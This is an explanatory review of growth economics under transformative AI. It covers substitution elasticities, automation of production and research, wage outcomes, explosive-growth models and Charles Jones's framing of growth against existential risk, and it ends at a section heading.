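# Economic growth under transformative AI and the trade-off with existential risk

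## Growth, automation and risk: the concepts needed

In the economics of growth, transformative AI means artificial intelligence that lets capital (machines, buildings, software) replace human labour closely enough to drive growth on its own. This definition comes from *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), which reviews economists' models of such an economy. In some of those models, output grows many times faster than it does in any rich country today.

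A second body of work starts from the possibility that the same technology could end humanity. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, studied growth and this risk together in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He thinks an AI capable of profoundly raising living standards is also the AI most likely to pose an existential risk, so he expects the gains and the danger to arrive together. In a later set of lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), Jones presented the trade-off as a thought experiment called "the Oppenheimer question". In it, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year if nothing goes wrong, but there is a small one-time chance that it kills everyone. Jones asks whether society should develop it if that chance is 1 per cent, or if it is 10 per cent.

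An answer needs a theory of where growth comes from and some way to weigh extra income against extra danger of death.

### The regularities that transformative AI would break

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year for some 150 years. At that rate, income doubles every 35 years. Jones estimates that American output per person is now about 18 times its 1870 level. The labour share, the fraction of national income that workers receive as wages and other compensation, has also stayed roughly constant at about two thirds, and the owners of capital receive the rest.

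Nicholas Kaldor identified both patterns in 1957, and economists call them the Kaldor facts. He had only American and British data from the mid-19th to the mid-20th century, but according to Trammell and Korinek, the patterns soon turned up in other industrial countries and held in the decades that followed. The patterns are approximate, and the labour share in particular has drifted down in recent decades.

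This steadiness is odd because machines were taking over human work the whole time. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a book chapter that much of the later work builds on, Aghion, Jones and Jones trace this process from the spinning jenny through the steam engine and electricity to computer chips. Jones points out that growth has not sped up over the last 150 years, despite the arrival of electricity, engines and semiconductors. Anyone who models AI as more automation therefore has to explain why automation in that period did not change the growth rate or the labour share.

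The Kaldor facts are not laws of nature either. World growth was close to zero for most of history and rose with the Industrial Revolution. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes that change as a switch in the scarce input. Land was scarce at first, and population grew to whatever number the land could feed. Once people could accumulate machines and improve technology, labour became the scarce input, wages rose, and living standards in advanced economies increased about twentyfold. AI and robots that can do human work would end the scarcity of labour, since factories can make more of them.

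### Production and substitution

A production function is an equation that relates output, Y, to inputs, here capital, K, and labour, L. Growth economists usually assume constant returns to scale, so that doubling both inputs doubles output. They also assume that in a competitive market each input earns its marginal product, the output that one more unit of it adds. The production function then determines both total income and how it is divided between workers and owners of capital.

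Much of the dispute over AI and growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, a property of this function. If one input becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to the other, buyers raise the relative quantity they use by σ per cent. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), an earlier version of the review for non-economists, gives everyday examples. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because an extra left shoe is useless alone. Other goods are poor substitutes for food, so people spent a larger share of their income on food when it was scarce. Factory goods easily replace handmade ones, so people spent a larger share of their income on factory goods as these became plentiful.

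A small example shows the effect on a whole economy. Suppose one unit of capital and one unit of labour, with equal weight in production, make one unit of output, and capital then grows while labour stays fixed.

| Elasticity σ | Output with 10 units of capital | Output with 100 units of capital | Labour share with 100 units of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (gross complements) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 99% |
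| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 10 | 50% |
| 2 (gross substitutes) | 4.3 | 30 | 9% |

With σ at 0.5, output never exceeds 2 however many machines the economy has, because labour is the bottleneck. When σ is 2, adding machines raises output without limit and labour's share falls towards zero. Wages can still rise as that share falls. In the bottom row, workers receive 9 per cent of an output of 30, over five times what they had at the start. The middle row is the Cobb-Douglas case, Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), where A is the level of technology and α is capital's share of income, whatever the quantities of capital and labour. In the example α is one half; in real economies it is about one third.

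The example also shows why machines alone cannot explain the economic record of the past 150 years. If σ is 1 or less, growth from accumulating capital fades out. If σ is above 1, the growth can last, but capital's share rises towards 100 per cent, which has not happened. Technology that makes each worker more effective fits both Kaldor facts. When effective labour per person grows by 2 per cent a year, capital and output per person also grow by 2 per cent, and the shares stay constant. Trammell and Korinek read the evidence as putting σ at or below 1 today, and in these terms transformative AI is AI that raises it above 1.

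### Output as many tasks

Most economists now explain how a technology could change σ by splitting production into tasks, as Joseph Zeira did in a 1998 model. Making a car or treating a patient takes many separate tasks. People can do all of them, but machines can do only those that someone has worked out how to automate. Within an automated task, one unit of capital does the work of one unit of labour. But different tasks can be poor substitutes for each other. For example, a hospital with software that reads scans instantly still needs someone to perform surgery.

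When the elasticity between tasks is below 1, the tasks that improve slowly hold back production as a whole. Aghion and colleagues call this "weak link" production. They take the idea from William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as agriculture, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those with slow productivity growth, including many services, tend to expand. In recent work on the history of automation, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti write that automation's main benefit comes from replacing slow-improving humans with fast-improving machines on each newly automated task.

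The task-based view suggests why σ for the whole economy might jump. As long as some essential tasks need people, capital and labour are complements, because the tasks themselves are complements. Once machines can do every task, capital and labour become perfect substitutes. Technology also creates new tasks along the way, so counting how many of today's jobs have been automated may understate how much automation remains. Trammell and Korinek nonetheless think this process has an end point, because people have a finite set of mental and physical abilities, and machines with all of them could also do any new task.

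Zeira's own version conflicts with the Kaldor facts. He set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 1, which makes capital's share of income equal to the share of tasks that machines do. The model therefore predicts that automation in the twentieth century raised both the capital share and the growth rate. Later task models are largely attempts to avoid that prediction.

### Where technology comes from

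So far technology has simply grown. In most modern theories it is the product of research, and the idea production function describes how. In the form that this literature mostly uses, the growth rate of technology is

g_A = θ · A^(−β) · R^λ

where A is the level of technology, R is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ gives the returns to research effort: 1 per cent more effort raises the growth rate of technology by λ per cent of itself. It falls below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

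Suppose that β is positive and that only people do research. For g_A to stay constant, the rise in R^λ must exactly offset the fall in A^(−β). That happens when λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A, so

g_A = (λ/β) × growth rate of research effort.

If λ = 1 and β = 3, the ratio λ/β is one third, which is about the value Trammell and Korinek cite from work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Each doubling of technology then multiplies by eight the number of researchers needed to keep technology growing at the same rate. If the number of researchers rises by 3 per cent a year, technology grows by 1 per cent a year. If the number stops rising, growth slows gradually, from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent after fifty years and 0.25 per cent after a hundred. A country can move a larger share of its people into research for a while, but that share cannot exceed 100 per cent,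 so lasting growth eventually requires a growing population.

Historical evidence seems to support a positive β, since the number of researchers has increased enormously over the past century while the growth rate of technology has not risen. However, this evidence identifies only the ratio λ/β. Both numbers could be large or both could be close to zero, and if they are close to zero, extra researchers, human or artificial, would hardly matter.

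If machines can do research, R depends on the stock of computers instead of the number of births. Better technology raises output, the extra output pays for more computers, and those computers improve technology further.

### Four shapes of growth

Economists who write about "explosive" growth do not always have the same curve in mind. The table follows four economies that start with an income of 1. Income grows by a constant 2 per cent a year in the first and by a constant 10 per cent in the second. In the third, growth starts at 2 per cent and the growth rate itself doubles every ten years, which makes the path double-exponential. In the fourth, growth also starts at 2 per cent but rises in proportion to income, so that twice the income means twice the growth rate. That path is hyperbolic. (All four compound continuously.)

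| Path | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 40 | Year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential, 2% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Faster exponential, 10% | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20 | 55 | 148 |
| Double-exponential | 1.3 | 2.4 | 7.5 | 76 | about 7,700 |
| Hyperbolic | 1.25 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 5 | infinite |

For forty years, the hyperbolic economy looks the least extreme of the three fast-growing economies. Its income first doubles in 25 years, then in 12.5, then in about six. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, income becomes infinite after 50 years, which is what an economic "singularity" literally means. Growth in the double-exponential economy also accelerates forever, but income remains finite on every date.

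No real economy can reach infinite output, so Trammell and Korinek treat paths that lead there as descriptions of what might happen for a time, until land, energy or some other constraint that barely matters now begins to limit growth. For the same reason, the shape of a growth path can matter less than its speed. If explosive growth means 20 per cent a year or more, the double-exponential economy reaches that rate in year 33 and the hyperbolic one in year 45. The 10 per cent economy never does, though it ends up 148 times richer.

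### Weighing income against the danger of death

The curvature of utility, γ, measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. In the form that Jones uses, an extra dollar is worth c^(−γ) to someone who consumes c. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount and utility has no upper limit. When γ is 2, doubling a person's consumption cuts the value of the next dollar to a quarter, and total utility has an upper limit. Doubling today's consumption would bring a person halfway from their current utility to that limit.

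To put a monetary value on the risk of death, economists use the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Jones uses about $10 million for the United States. Spread over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might still have, that is $250,000 a year, or roughly six times average consumption of about $40,000. This ratio, v, is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. In terms of utility, it equals u(c)/(c·u′(c)), the utility of a year of life divided by that year's consumption valued at its marginal utility. Jones calculates from the same $10 million that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to one person, more than a year's output per head. Because these values come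 from choices about small risks, applying them to a 1 or 10 per cent chance of extinction is an extrapolation.

### The main authors and their questions

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set much of the agenda by asking whether economists can reconcile the arrival of AI with the steady growth and capital share of the twentieth century, whether the answer changes when AI automates research as well as production, and under what conditions AI could bring about a singularity. In a 2021 article, William Nordhaus asked whether a singularity was already approaching. According to Trammell and Korinek, he worked out which trends should appear beforehand, such as a rising growth rate, a rising capital share, or a rising share of income spent on computer-produced goods, and looked for them in the data.

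Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek put these and many other models into a common framework. They ask when AI would cause the Kaldor facts to stop holding and what would then happen to wages. They treat the automation of production and the automation of research separately to isolate the effect of each. They decline to say how likely any scenario is.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones later turned to existential risk, asking when society should continue developing AI and when it should stop. He keeps his models simple because nobody can measure some of the numbers they depend on. In 2025 he took up the more practical question of how much of its income a society should spend to make an existential catastrophe less likely.

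## The case that automating production makes growth explosive

If machines can do all the work of making more machines, growth rises sharply even if people still do all the research. Trammell and Korinek reach this conclusion in their 2026 review in the *Annual Review of Economics*, and they think it holds under almost any standard assumptions. Automating research as well would speed up the change.

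Labour currently limits growth, which lasts only as long as technology keeps making workers more effective. Machines that can replace workers remove that limit.

### Machines that make machines

In the simplest case, machines and workers are perfect substitutes:

Y = AK + BL

The number of workers, L, is fixed. B is what one worker produces in a year, and A is what one unit of capital produces. In this equation, A measures the productivity of capital alone, not the general level of technology. Since output can become capital, A is also the number of machines one machine can build in a year.

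Suppose that society saves a fraction s of its output and that a fraction d of its capital wears out each year. The capital stock then grows by sY − dK. Dividing by K gives its growth rate:

g_K = sA − d + sBL/K

The last term, investment out of what workers produce, shrinks towards zero as machines multiply. The rest, sA − d, doesn't depend on the amount of capital. In a Cobb-Douglas economy, by contrast, growth from saving alone slows towards zero.

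If society saves 30 per cent of output, A is 0.5 and 5 per cent of capital wears out each year, capital eventually grows by 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 10 per cent a year. The table shows such an economy, starting from a point where workers earn two thirds of income.

| Year | Output (start = 1) | Wage (start = 1) | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1 | 20% |
| 20 | 9.5 | 1 | 7% |
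| 30 | 26 | 1 | 2.5% |

Nobody in this economy has invented anything since year 0. All of the growth comes from saving.

The result depends heavily on A. If A is 0.2, the same saving gives growth of only 1 per cent a year, which is slower than US growth today. Trammell and Korinek allow for this, since they expect rapid growth unless people save almost nothing or machines replicate very slowly.

A would probably rise, however, because once workers are no longer the bottleneck, inventors earn more by improving machines than by making workers more effective. If human researchers raise A by 2 per cent a year, capital growth in the example rises from 10 per cent a year to 25 per cent after 35 years, when A has doubled, and to 55 per cent after another 35. This is double-exponential growth. Over the first 35 years, the stock of machines grows about 350-fold, compared with 33-fold if A had stayed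 at 0.5. A lower starting value of A delays the explosion but does not prevent it. If A starts at 0.2, growth passes 20 per cent a year after about 70 years.

Machines might also replace people in making capital goods but not in making what people consume. The capital stock can still grow explosively, but consumption may not. If labour and capital are strict complements in making consumer goods, consumption grows only as fast as workers become more effective. In the Cobb-Douglas case, with a capital share of one third, capital growth of 10 per cent a year raises consumption by 3.3 per cent a year, and the labour share in consumer goods does not fall. Trammell and Korinek set the Cobb-Douglas case aside because it requires an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1.

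### Why lower saving does not normally prevent it

People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, which might seem to undo the whole process. However, the return on saving also rises with A. For someone who plans sensibly over time, consumption grows at the rate

g_c = (A − d − ρ)/γ

where ρ is the rate at which people discount the future and γ is the curvature of utility. A higher γ means that people care less about being richer later, so they save less. Take a high value, γ = 4, with ρ at 4 per cent and depreciation at 5 per cent. Consumption then grows by about 10 per cent a year when A is 0.5, and by about 23 per cent when A has doubled. With γ at 2, both rates would be twice as high. Less willingness to save therefore slows growth without stopping the acceleration. To stop it, γ itself would have to rise without limit, and fast enough, as people got richer.

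Automation also changes who receives income. Trammell and Korinek cite work by Andrew Berg and colleagues, who point out that people living mostly on wages save less than people living mostly on capital income. Shifting income towards owners of capital would therefore raise total saving. Trammell and Korinek also cite economists who study the opposite case, in which most capital belongs to retirees who want to spend soon.

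### Rising wages eventually make robots profitable

All of this assumes that machines able to replace workers exist and are cheap enough to use. AI research could bring that about suddenly, but ordinary growth would do it too. Economists have known since at least the 1960s that high wages encourage automation. According to Trammell and Korinek, Robin Hanson in 2001 and Sasaki in 2023 applied this reasoning to machines that can do every task.

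Suppose someone already knows how to build a robot that does everything a worker does, but it costs far too much. If its price stays fixed while technology elsewhere improves, wages rise each year and the return on ordinary equipment stays the same. Eventually, a firm earns more by buying robots than by buying more equipment for its workers. With a capital share of one third, this happens when capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot. If the robot costs 20 times too much today and capital per worker grows by 2 per cent a year, robots become worth buying in about 150 years, even without any progress in robotics.

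From then on, capital and labour are perfect substitutes at the margin, and output grows as in the first example. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth with a collapsing labour share will probably arrive at some point, whether or not current data show any sign of it. Their only technical assumption is that machines able to do all work are possible at some price. Faster progress in AI mainly makes this growth arrive sooner.

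### Natural resources

Critics often object that limited supplies of land, energy or minerals will stop explosive growth. How much these limits matter depends on how well machines can substitute for those resources.

Trammell and Korinek focus on the Cobb-Douglas case, in which a fixed resource (call it land) always earns the same share of income. Let that share be 5 per cent. After full automation, capital earns everything that land does not, so α rises from about one third to 0.95. In the long run capital grows as fast as output, which gives

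g_Y = g_A + α·g_Y, so g_Y = g_A/(1 − α)

where A is again the general level of technology. With α at one third, output grows 1.5 times as fast as technology, and with α at 0.95 it grows 20 times as fast. Technology growth of 1.33 per cent a year would thus give 2 per cent output growth before automation and about 27 per cent after it.

Growth would take a long time to reach 27 per cent. With the saving and depreciation rates used above and an initial output-to-capital ratio of one half, it begins near 11 per cent and is still about 17 per cent after 50 years. Including land also makes growth exponential instead of double-exponential, and growth again lasts only as long as research keeps improving technology. If human researchers find ideas more slowly because their numbers have stopped rising, output growth eventually slows too, though it remains a large multiple of technology growth.

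If machines and resources are strict complements, adding machines can raise output only up to a ceiling. For example, if the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5 and resources initially earn 5 per cent of income, even an unlimited number of machines could raise output only 20-fold, and the owners of the resources would end up with nearly all income. After that, output could grow only as fast as people found ways to get more from each unit of land or energy. A 20-fold rise is slightly more than the increase in American output per person since 1870, so a period of explosive growth could come before output reached the ceiling.

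Trammell and Korinek doubt that a hard limit of this kind is near. Payments for natural resources make up less than 5 per cent of income, and that share is not clearly rising. Humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface, and rare-earth metals occur at low concentrations throughout the crust. But explosive growth would quickly erode even a large margin. If energy use rose in step with output at 20 per cent a year, it would grow 5,000-fold in about 47 years. The resource share may also be low partly because past inventions used resources more efficiently. If so, it could rise once machines multiply faster than such inventions arrive.

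### What happens to wages

In nearly all of these cases the labour share falls to zero, but wages may rise or fall.

If machines are perfect substitutes for workers, a worker earns B, the amount one person can produce alone, however many machines there are. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of robots to immigration by people with the same skills as the existing population. Once investment has caught up with the larger workforce, wages return to their previous level. If the newcomers have different skills, existing workers as a group gain from trading with them, although some occupations lose. Similarly, wages rise quickly when machines are good but imperfect substitutes. If workers become no more effective, wages grow at g_Y/σ, so output growth of 20 per cent a year with σ at 2 means wage growth of 10 per cent.

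Automation can also take capital away from workers. Suppose one part of the economy uses only robots, and people work with equipment in the other part. When robots improve, investors move money from equipment into robots, and each worker has less equipment. If capital earns one third of the income in the human sector, wages fall unless productivity there grows more than half as fast as the efficiency of robots.

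A fixed supply of land makes the outlook for wages worse, because workers and machines compete for it. If technology improves only the machines and they are perfect substitutes for people, wages fall towards zero. With a land share of 5 per cent, wages keep rising as long as σ is below 20. The table gives Trammell and Korinek's long-run results when only production is automated and technology comes to improve mainly machines.

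| Machines as substitutes for labour | Output growth | Labour share | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect, no fixed resource | Double-exponential | Falls to zero | Rise double-exponentially |
| Perfect, no fixed resource | Double-exponential | Falls to zero | Stagnate |
| Imperfect, with fixed land | Permanently faster | Falls to zero | Rise or fall |
| Perfect, with fixed land | Permanently faster | Falls to zero | Fall to zero |

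Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, trace how wages reach the end points that these results describe. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can perform every task that people can. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines steadily become able to do more demanding tasks. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

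In this model, automation at first raises wages, because machines are plentiful and each newly automated task lets people concentrate on the tasks that remain. But as those tasks run out, workers crowd into fewer and fewer of them. Labour stops being scarce before machines can do everything, when capital per worker equals the ratio of automated to non-automated tasks. With 10 units of capital per worker, this happens when machines can do 10 of every 11 tasks. After that, an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine. More investment makes workers scarce again, so the path of wages depends on how fast tasks are automated relative to how fast saving adds capital.

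Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of this race:

- In "business as usual", machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows by about 2 per cent a year, and wages rise almost in step.
- If automation is complete after 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the process ends. Growth settles at 18 per cent a year.
- If it is complete after 5 years, the collapse comes after about 3 years.
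- If machines quickly take over many tasks but a long tail remains, wages collapse and then start to recover around year 9, once the economy has built enough capital.

The 18 per cent comes from the formula for consumption growth given earlier, with A at 0.5, depreciation at 10 per cent, ρ at 4 per cent and γ at 2. These values also imply that people save 56 per cent of income. If they saved 30 per cent, the same economy would grow by only 5 per cent a year.

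With these parameters, the wage after full automation is about 36 per cent of its starting value. Trammell and Korinek accept that wages would rise at first but question how far they would later fall. Nobody can directly observe how productive workers would be without complementary capital, and the same economic data fit other versions of the model with a higher or lower final wage.

Even in the business-as-usual case, adding a fixed resource with a 10 per cent share of income makes wages peak after about 10 years. Labour stops being scarce after 25 years, although some tasks always remain that only people can do. The resource limits how much capital is worth accumulating, so automation eventually outpaces capital accumulation.

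### Work after AGI

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't Be Missed*, is more optimistic about total wages. He divides work into "bottleneck" tasks, such as producing energy and running logistics, and "accessory" tasks. To keep growing, an economy must expand its bottleneck tasks or pay ever more for them, but it can grow without expanding accessory tasks. He suggests that accessory work might include crafts, fine dining and religious services.

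AGI in his model is a recipe for turning computing power into any kind of work. As computing power grows, machines take on all bottleneck work, while people may keep some accessory work because using computers for it would be wasteful. Output then becomes

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power and H is the computing power needed to reproduce what people do. A worker earns at most the value of the computing power that their work saves. Wages therefore stop growing, output grows as fast as Q, and the labour share goes to zero.

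Based on Restrepo's figures, this limit still appears to be some way off. He puts the human brain at 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second and all the world's computers at about 10^21. Eight billion brains would have between ten thousand and ten million times as much computing power as the machines. Trammell and Korinek report that the stock of Nvidia's AI chips has doubled about every ten months. If all computing power grew that fast, machines would match the combined computing power of human brains in roughly 11 to 19 years, and the labour share would keep falling after that.

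Restrepo nonetheless proves that total wages end up higher than before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before. If an efficient economy employs them elsewhere, their work there must be worth at least as much. He notes that the proof fails if AGI uses up a finite resource that workers also need, which is the same danger as in the models with fixed land.

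Restrepo's result is compatible with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse because they use different starting points. Restrepo compares the final wage with the wage in an economy that has no computing power. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after full automation is also no lower than in an economy where machines do nothing. It is lower than today's wage because workers today benefit from being scarce while machines are plentiful. Korinek and Suh's comparison is therefore more relevant to whether people would be worse off than they are now, although the size of the fall is uncertain.

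Korinek and Suh derive growth from saving, whereas Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given. His model produces explosive growth only if something outside it makes computing power grow that fast.

### Putting numbers on the explosion

Two earlier works collected the arguments on whether AI could cause explosive growth. In 2021, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published Tom Davidson's report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed how AGI could accelerate growth. Both later worked on *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, a simulation model developed at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

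GATE models a feedback loop between AI spending and the whole economy. The spending buys chips and funds research into better chips and software. Together these determine "effective compute", the number of calculations adjusted for software efficiency. As developers train AI on more effective compute, it can do a larger share of tasks, until at some threshold it can do all of them. When run, the trained systems serve as "digital workers" for those tasks. The extra output pays for more chips, and the economy gradually comes to behave like the one with self-replicating machines.

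Several assumptions in Epoch's GATE model slow growth. Building chips or factories faster costs more per unit, and users can set physical limits on hardware and software efficiency. The model also leaves out the automation of research by AI and all technological progress unrelated to AI. But it does not isolate the effect of automating production, because spending on chip and software research can rise with output.

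Other assumptions raise the model's growth estimates. The model assumes that a planner makes all investment decisions for the good of society and, in the standard version, knows in advance how much computing power full automation needs. Real investors know much less and receive only part of the benefit from research. The Epoch team acknowledges that its treatment of research could bias the results substantially upwards. The model also leaves out shortages of training data and any difference in difficulty between physical and mental tasks.

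With its default settings, GATE gives economic growth of 23 per cent in 2027, a figure Epoch AI considers "extremely unlikely" to be correct. Epoch AI therefore built three additions, switched off by default, that might lower the growth rate: companies capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how far automation can go, and displaced workers have trouble moving to other tasks. GATE is more useful for showing how growth changes with such assumptions than for predicting growth in a particular year.

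More recent work on the same years includes much lower figures. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models 2026 to 2030, with AI taking over a growing share of cognitive work and displaced workers having to search for jobs in other occupations. In the mildest of its three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030.

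## The case that automating research makes growth explosive

Automating research adds another feedback loop to economic growth. Better technology raises output, which funds more computers to run AI systems that do research, and their research improves technology further.

This loop is less certain to produce explosive growth than machines that make more machines. Each round adds researchers but uses up the easier ideas, and growth accelerates only if the extra researchers more than make up for the harder ideas that remain. Trammell and Korinek think that automating research alone would probably raise long-run growth only moderately, but that it has a better chance of causing an explosion more extreme than any from automating production alone.

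### If machines do only the research

Suppose that machines do all research but production still needs people. Labour and capital are complements in production, so output grows in proportion to technology times the number of workers, A·L. The stock of computers grows with output, so research effort, R, is also proportional to A·L. Putting this into the idea production function gives

g_A ∝ A^(−β) · (A·L)^λ = A^(λ−β) · L^λ

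where ∝ means "is proportional to". With a fixed number of workers, technology growth therefore speeds up if λ exceeds β, stays constant if they are equal, and slows down if β is larger. When it speeds up, the path is hyperbolic.

With λ = 1 and β = 3, each doubling of technology cuts its growth rate to a quarter with the loop, and to an eighth with a fixed number of human researchers. If technology growth starts at 1 per cent a year, after fifty years it falls to 0.5 per cent with the loop and 0.4 per cent without it.

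If the population grows, automating research raises long-run technology growth from λ/β to λ/(β − λ) times population growth. With the same values, it rises from one third to one half of population growth.

Even when λ exceeds β, the acceleration can take a long time. With λ = 1, β = 0.5 and initial growth of 2 per cent a year, technology growth doesn't reach 20 per cent until year 90, ten years before the level of technology becomes infinite in the model.

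Trammell and Korinek also expect a burst of growth when machines first take over research. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. Information processing equipment still accounts for less than 2 per cent of US GDP, so research effort could multiply many times before a shortage of workers to build chips held it back.

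Suppose research effort doubled every ten months, as the stock of Nvidia's chips has, again with λ = 1 and β = 3. Technology growth would rise from 1 per cent a year to about 14 per cent after four years, then level off near 28 per cent for as long as the doubling continued. The burst would eventually end, but by then research might have produced machines that can do all production work too, in which case fast growth would continue.

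### What past research suggests about λ and β

Economists estimate λ/β by dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort over a period of steady growth.

Bloom and colleagues' (2020) estimate of about one third for the whole economy doesn't account for changes in researchers' ability. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue that average ability fell as a larger share of the population went into research, so the effective workforce grew more slowly than the head count. Correcting for this, they estimate a ratio of about three fifths, which is still too low for an explosion. AI developers could avoid this decline in ability by running many copies of their best model.

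Some individual technologies have much higher ratios. Chip efficiency doubled about every 18 months while the semiconductor research workforce grew one fifth as fast, which gives a ratio of about 5. This estimate leaves out advances from other industries, so the true ratio is lower if chip makers relied heavily on them.

For AI software, Eth and Davidson (2025) reviewed studies of language models, computer vision and other areas. They estimate that the computing power needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved each year, which means that software efficiency has roughly doubled. The number of AI researchers has grown slightly more slowly than efficiency, so the ratio is above 1. Here too, the estimate leaves out advances from other fields, and it also leaves out the growth in computing power that researchers had for experiments.

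*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses more recent estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Its 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 per cent interval extends below 1 in two of them. They measure research effort by counting the people named on published papers, which misses researchers in neighbouring fields and may include people who contributed little.

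The table shows what each ratio would mean for a technology that determines how many artificial researchers can work on it, assuming λ = 1.

| Field | λ/β | Change in growth rate with each doubling of technology |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 1/3 | −75% |
| Whole economy, corrected for ability | 3/5 | −37% |
| AI software (average of the three subfields) | 1.4 | +21% |
| Semiconductors | 5 | +74% |

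All these estimates come from human research, and artificial researchers might have a different λ and β. Trammell and Korinek suggest λ could be higher because an AI system can grow larger, whereas a human team can only add separate brains that communicate slowly. They also cite Agrawal and colleagues, who suggest large models could search combinations of ideas too complex for any person to consider, which would lower β.

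Past growth in computing power could bias the software estimates in the other direction. Some of the best-known advances, such as the transformer architecture behind today's language models, bring large gains only when developers train models with a lot of computing power. Some of the past progress credited to researchers may therefore have depended on bigger computers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio would be lower if computing power stopped growing.

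### Automating part of production as well

The condition for explosive growth becomes easier to meet if capital also does more of the work in production. Suppose output follows the Cobb-Douglas form with a fixed population, and let κ be the exponent on capital in research:

Y ∝ A·K^α

g_A ∝ A^(−β)·K^κ

Capital grows in proportion to output in the long run, so K ∝ A·K^α, which gives K ∝ A^(1/(1−α)). Better technology raises output, some of the extra output becomes capital, and that capital raises output again. Substituting for K in the second equation gives

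g_A ∝ A^(κ/(1−α) − β)

Growth is therefore hyperbolic if κ/(1 − α) exceeds β. With κ = 1 and β = 3, this requires a capital share α above two thirds, about double its present level.

The next table gives the capital share needed for hyperbolic growth under other assumptions. When κ is 1, machines do all the research and λ is 1. When κ is lower, capital contributes less to research.

| Difficulty of new ideas (β) | κ = 1 | κ = 1/2 | κ = 1/3 |
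|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (Bloom and colleagues) | 67% | 83% | 89% |
| 1.67 (Ekerdt and Wu) | 40% | 70% | 80% |

The top left and bottom left cells differ only in the correction for researchers' ability. With that correction and full automation of research, the capital share would have to rise only from about 33 to 40 per cent. Without the correction, machines would have to take over a large part of production.

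When machines can replace people throughout production, α is effectively 1, and growth is hyperbolic for any positive κ, however hard ideas become to find. Natural resources change this only slightly if their share of income stays fixed. With a resource share of 5 per cent, α can rise to 0.95, and growth is still hyperbolic if κ is above 0.15, even with β at 3.

If machines can't substitute for resources, and resources take a larger share of income as they become scarce, growth would eventually slow even with both research and production automated, unless λ exceeded β. But with κ = 1 and β = 3, growth would keep accelerating until resources took a third of all income.

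### Software and chips

Better software lets the same chips run more artificial researchers, so an AI company doesn't have to wait for the wider economy to grow. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out this version of the loop. If C is the amount of computing power and A is the efficiency of AI software, research effort is C·A, and

g_A ∝ C^λ · A^(λ−β)

Acceleration again requires λ to exceed β, this time for AI software. The estimated ratio of λ to β for software is above 1, which is why most of the debate about an "intelligence explosion" concerns software. Chan and colleagues add that developers can use better software almost immediately, while better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

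*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that improve one another's technology, and an economy whose output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

Suppose that the number of chips is fixed and that λ/β is 0.7 for software and 0.4 for hardware, so that neither could sustain acceleration alone. If the effective number of artificial researchers grows by 10 per cent a year, software can improve by 7 per cent a year and hardware by 4 per cent. Together these improvements raise the number of researchers by 11 per cent, more than the 10 per cent that produced them. Growth accelerates in this case if the two ratios add up to more than 1. The calculation assumes that companies can upgrade all their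 chips as soon as hardware improves, so in practice the hardware part of the loop would take longer.

Davidson and colleagues also run a simulation based on recent trends in AI. When machines do all software research and just 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years.

Researchers at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, give rough odds in *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* that each loop could keep AI progress accelerating by itself. Software, the loop that could start soonest, has the lowest odds, at about 50 per cent. The odds are about 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production, the loop in which AI helps build more chips. These figures are the researchers' judgements, supported by qualitative arguments.

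### How fast the software loop could run

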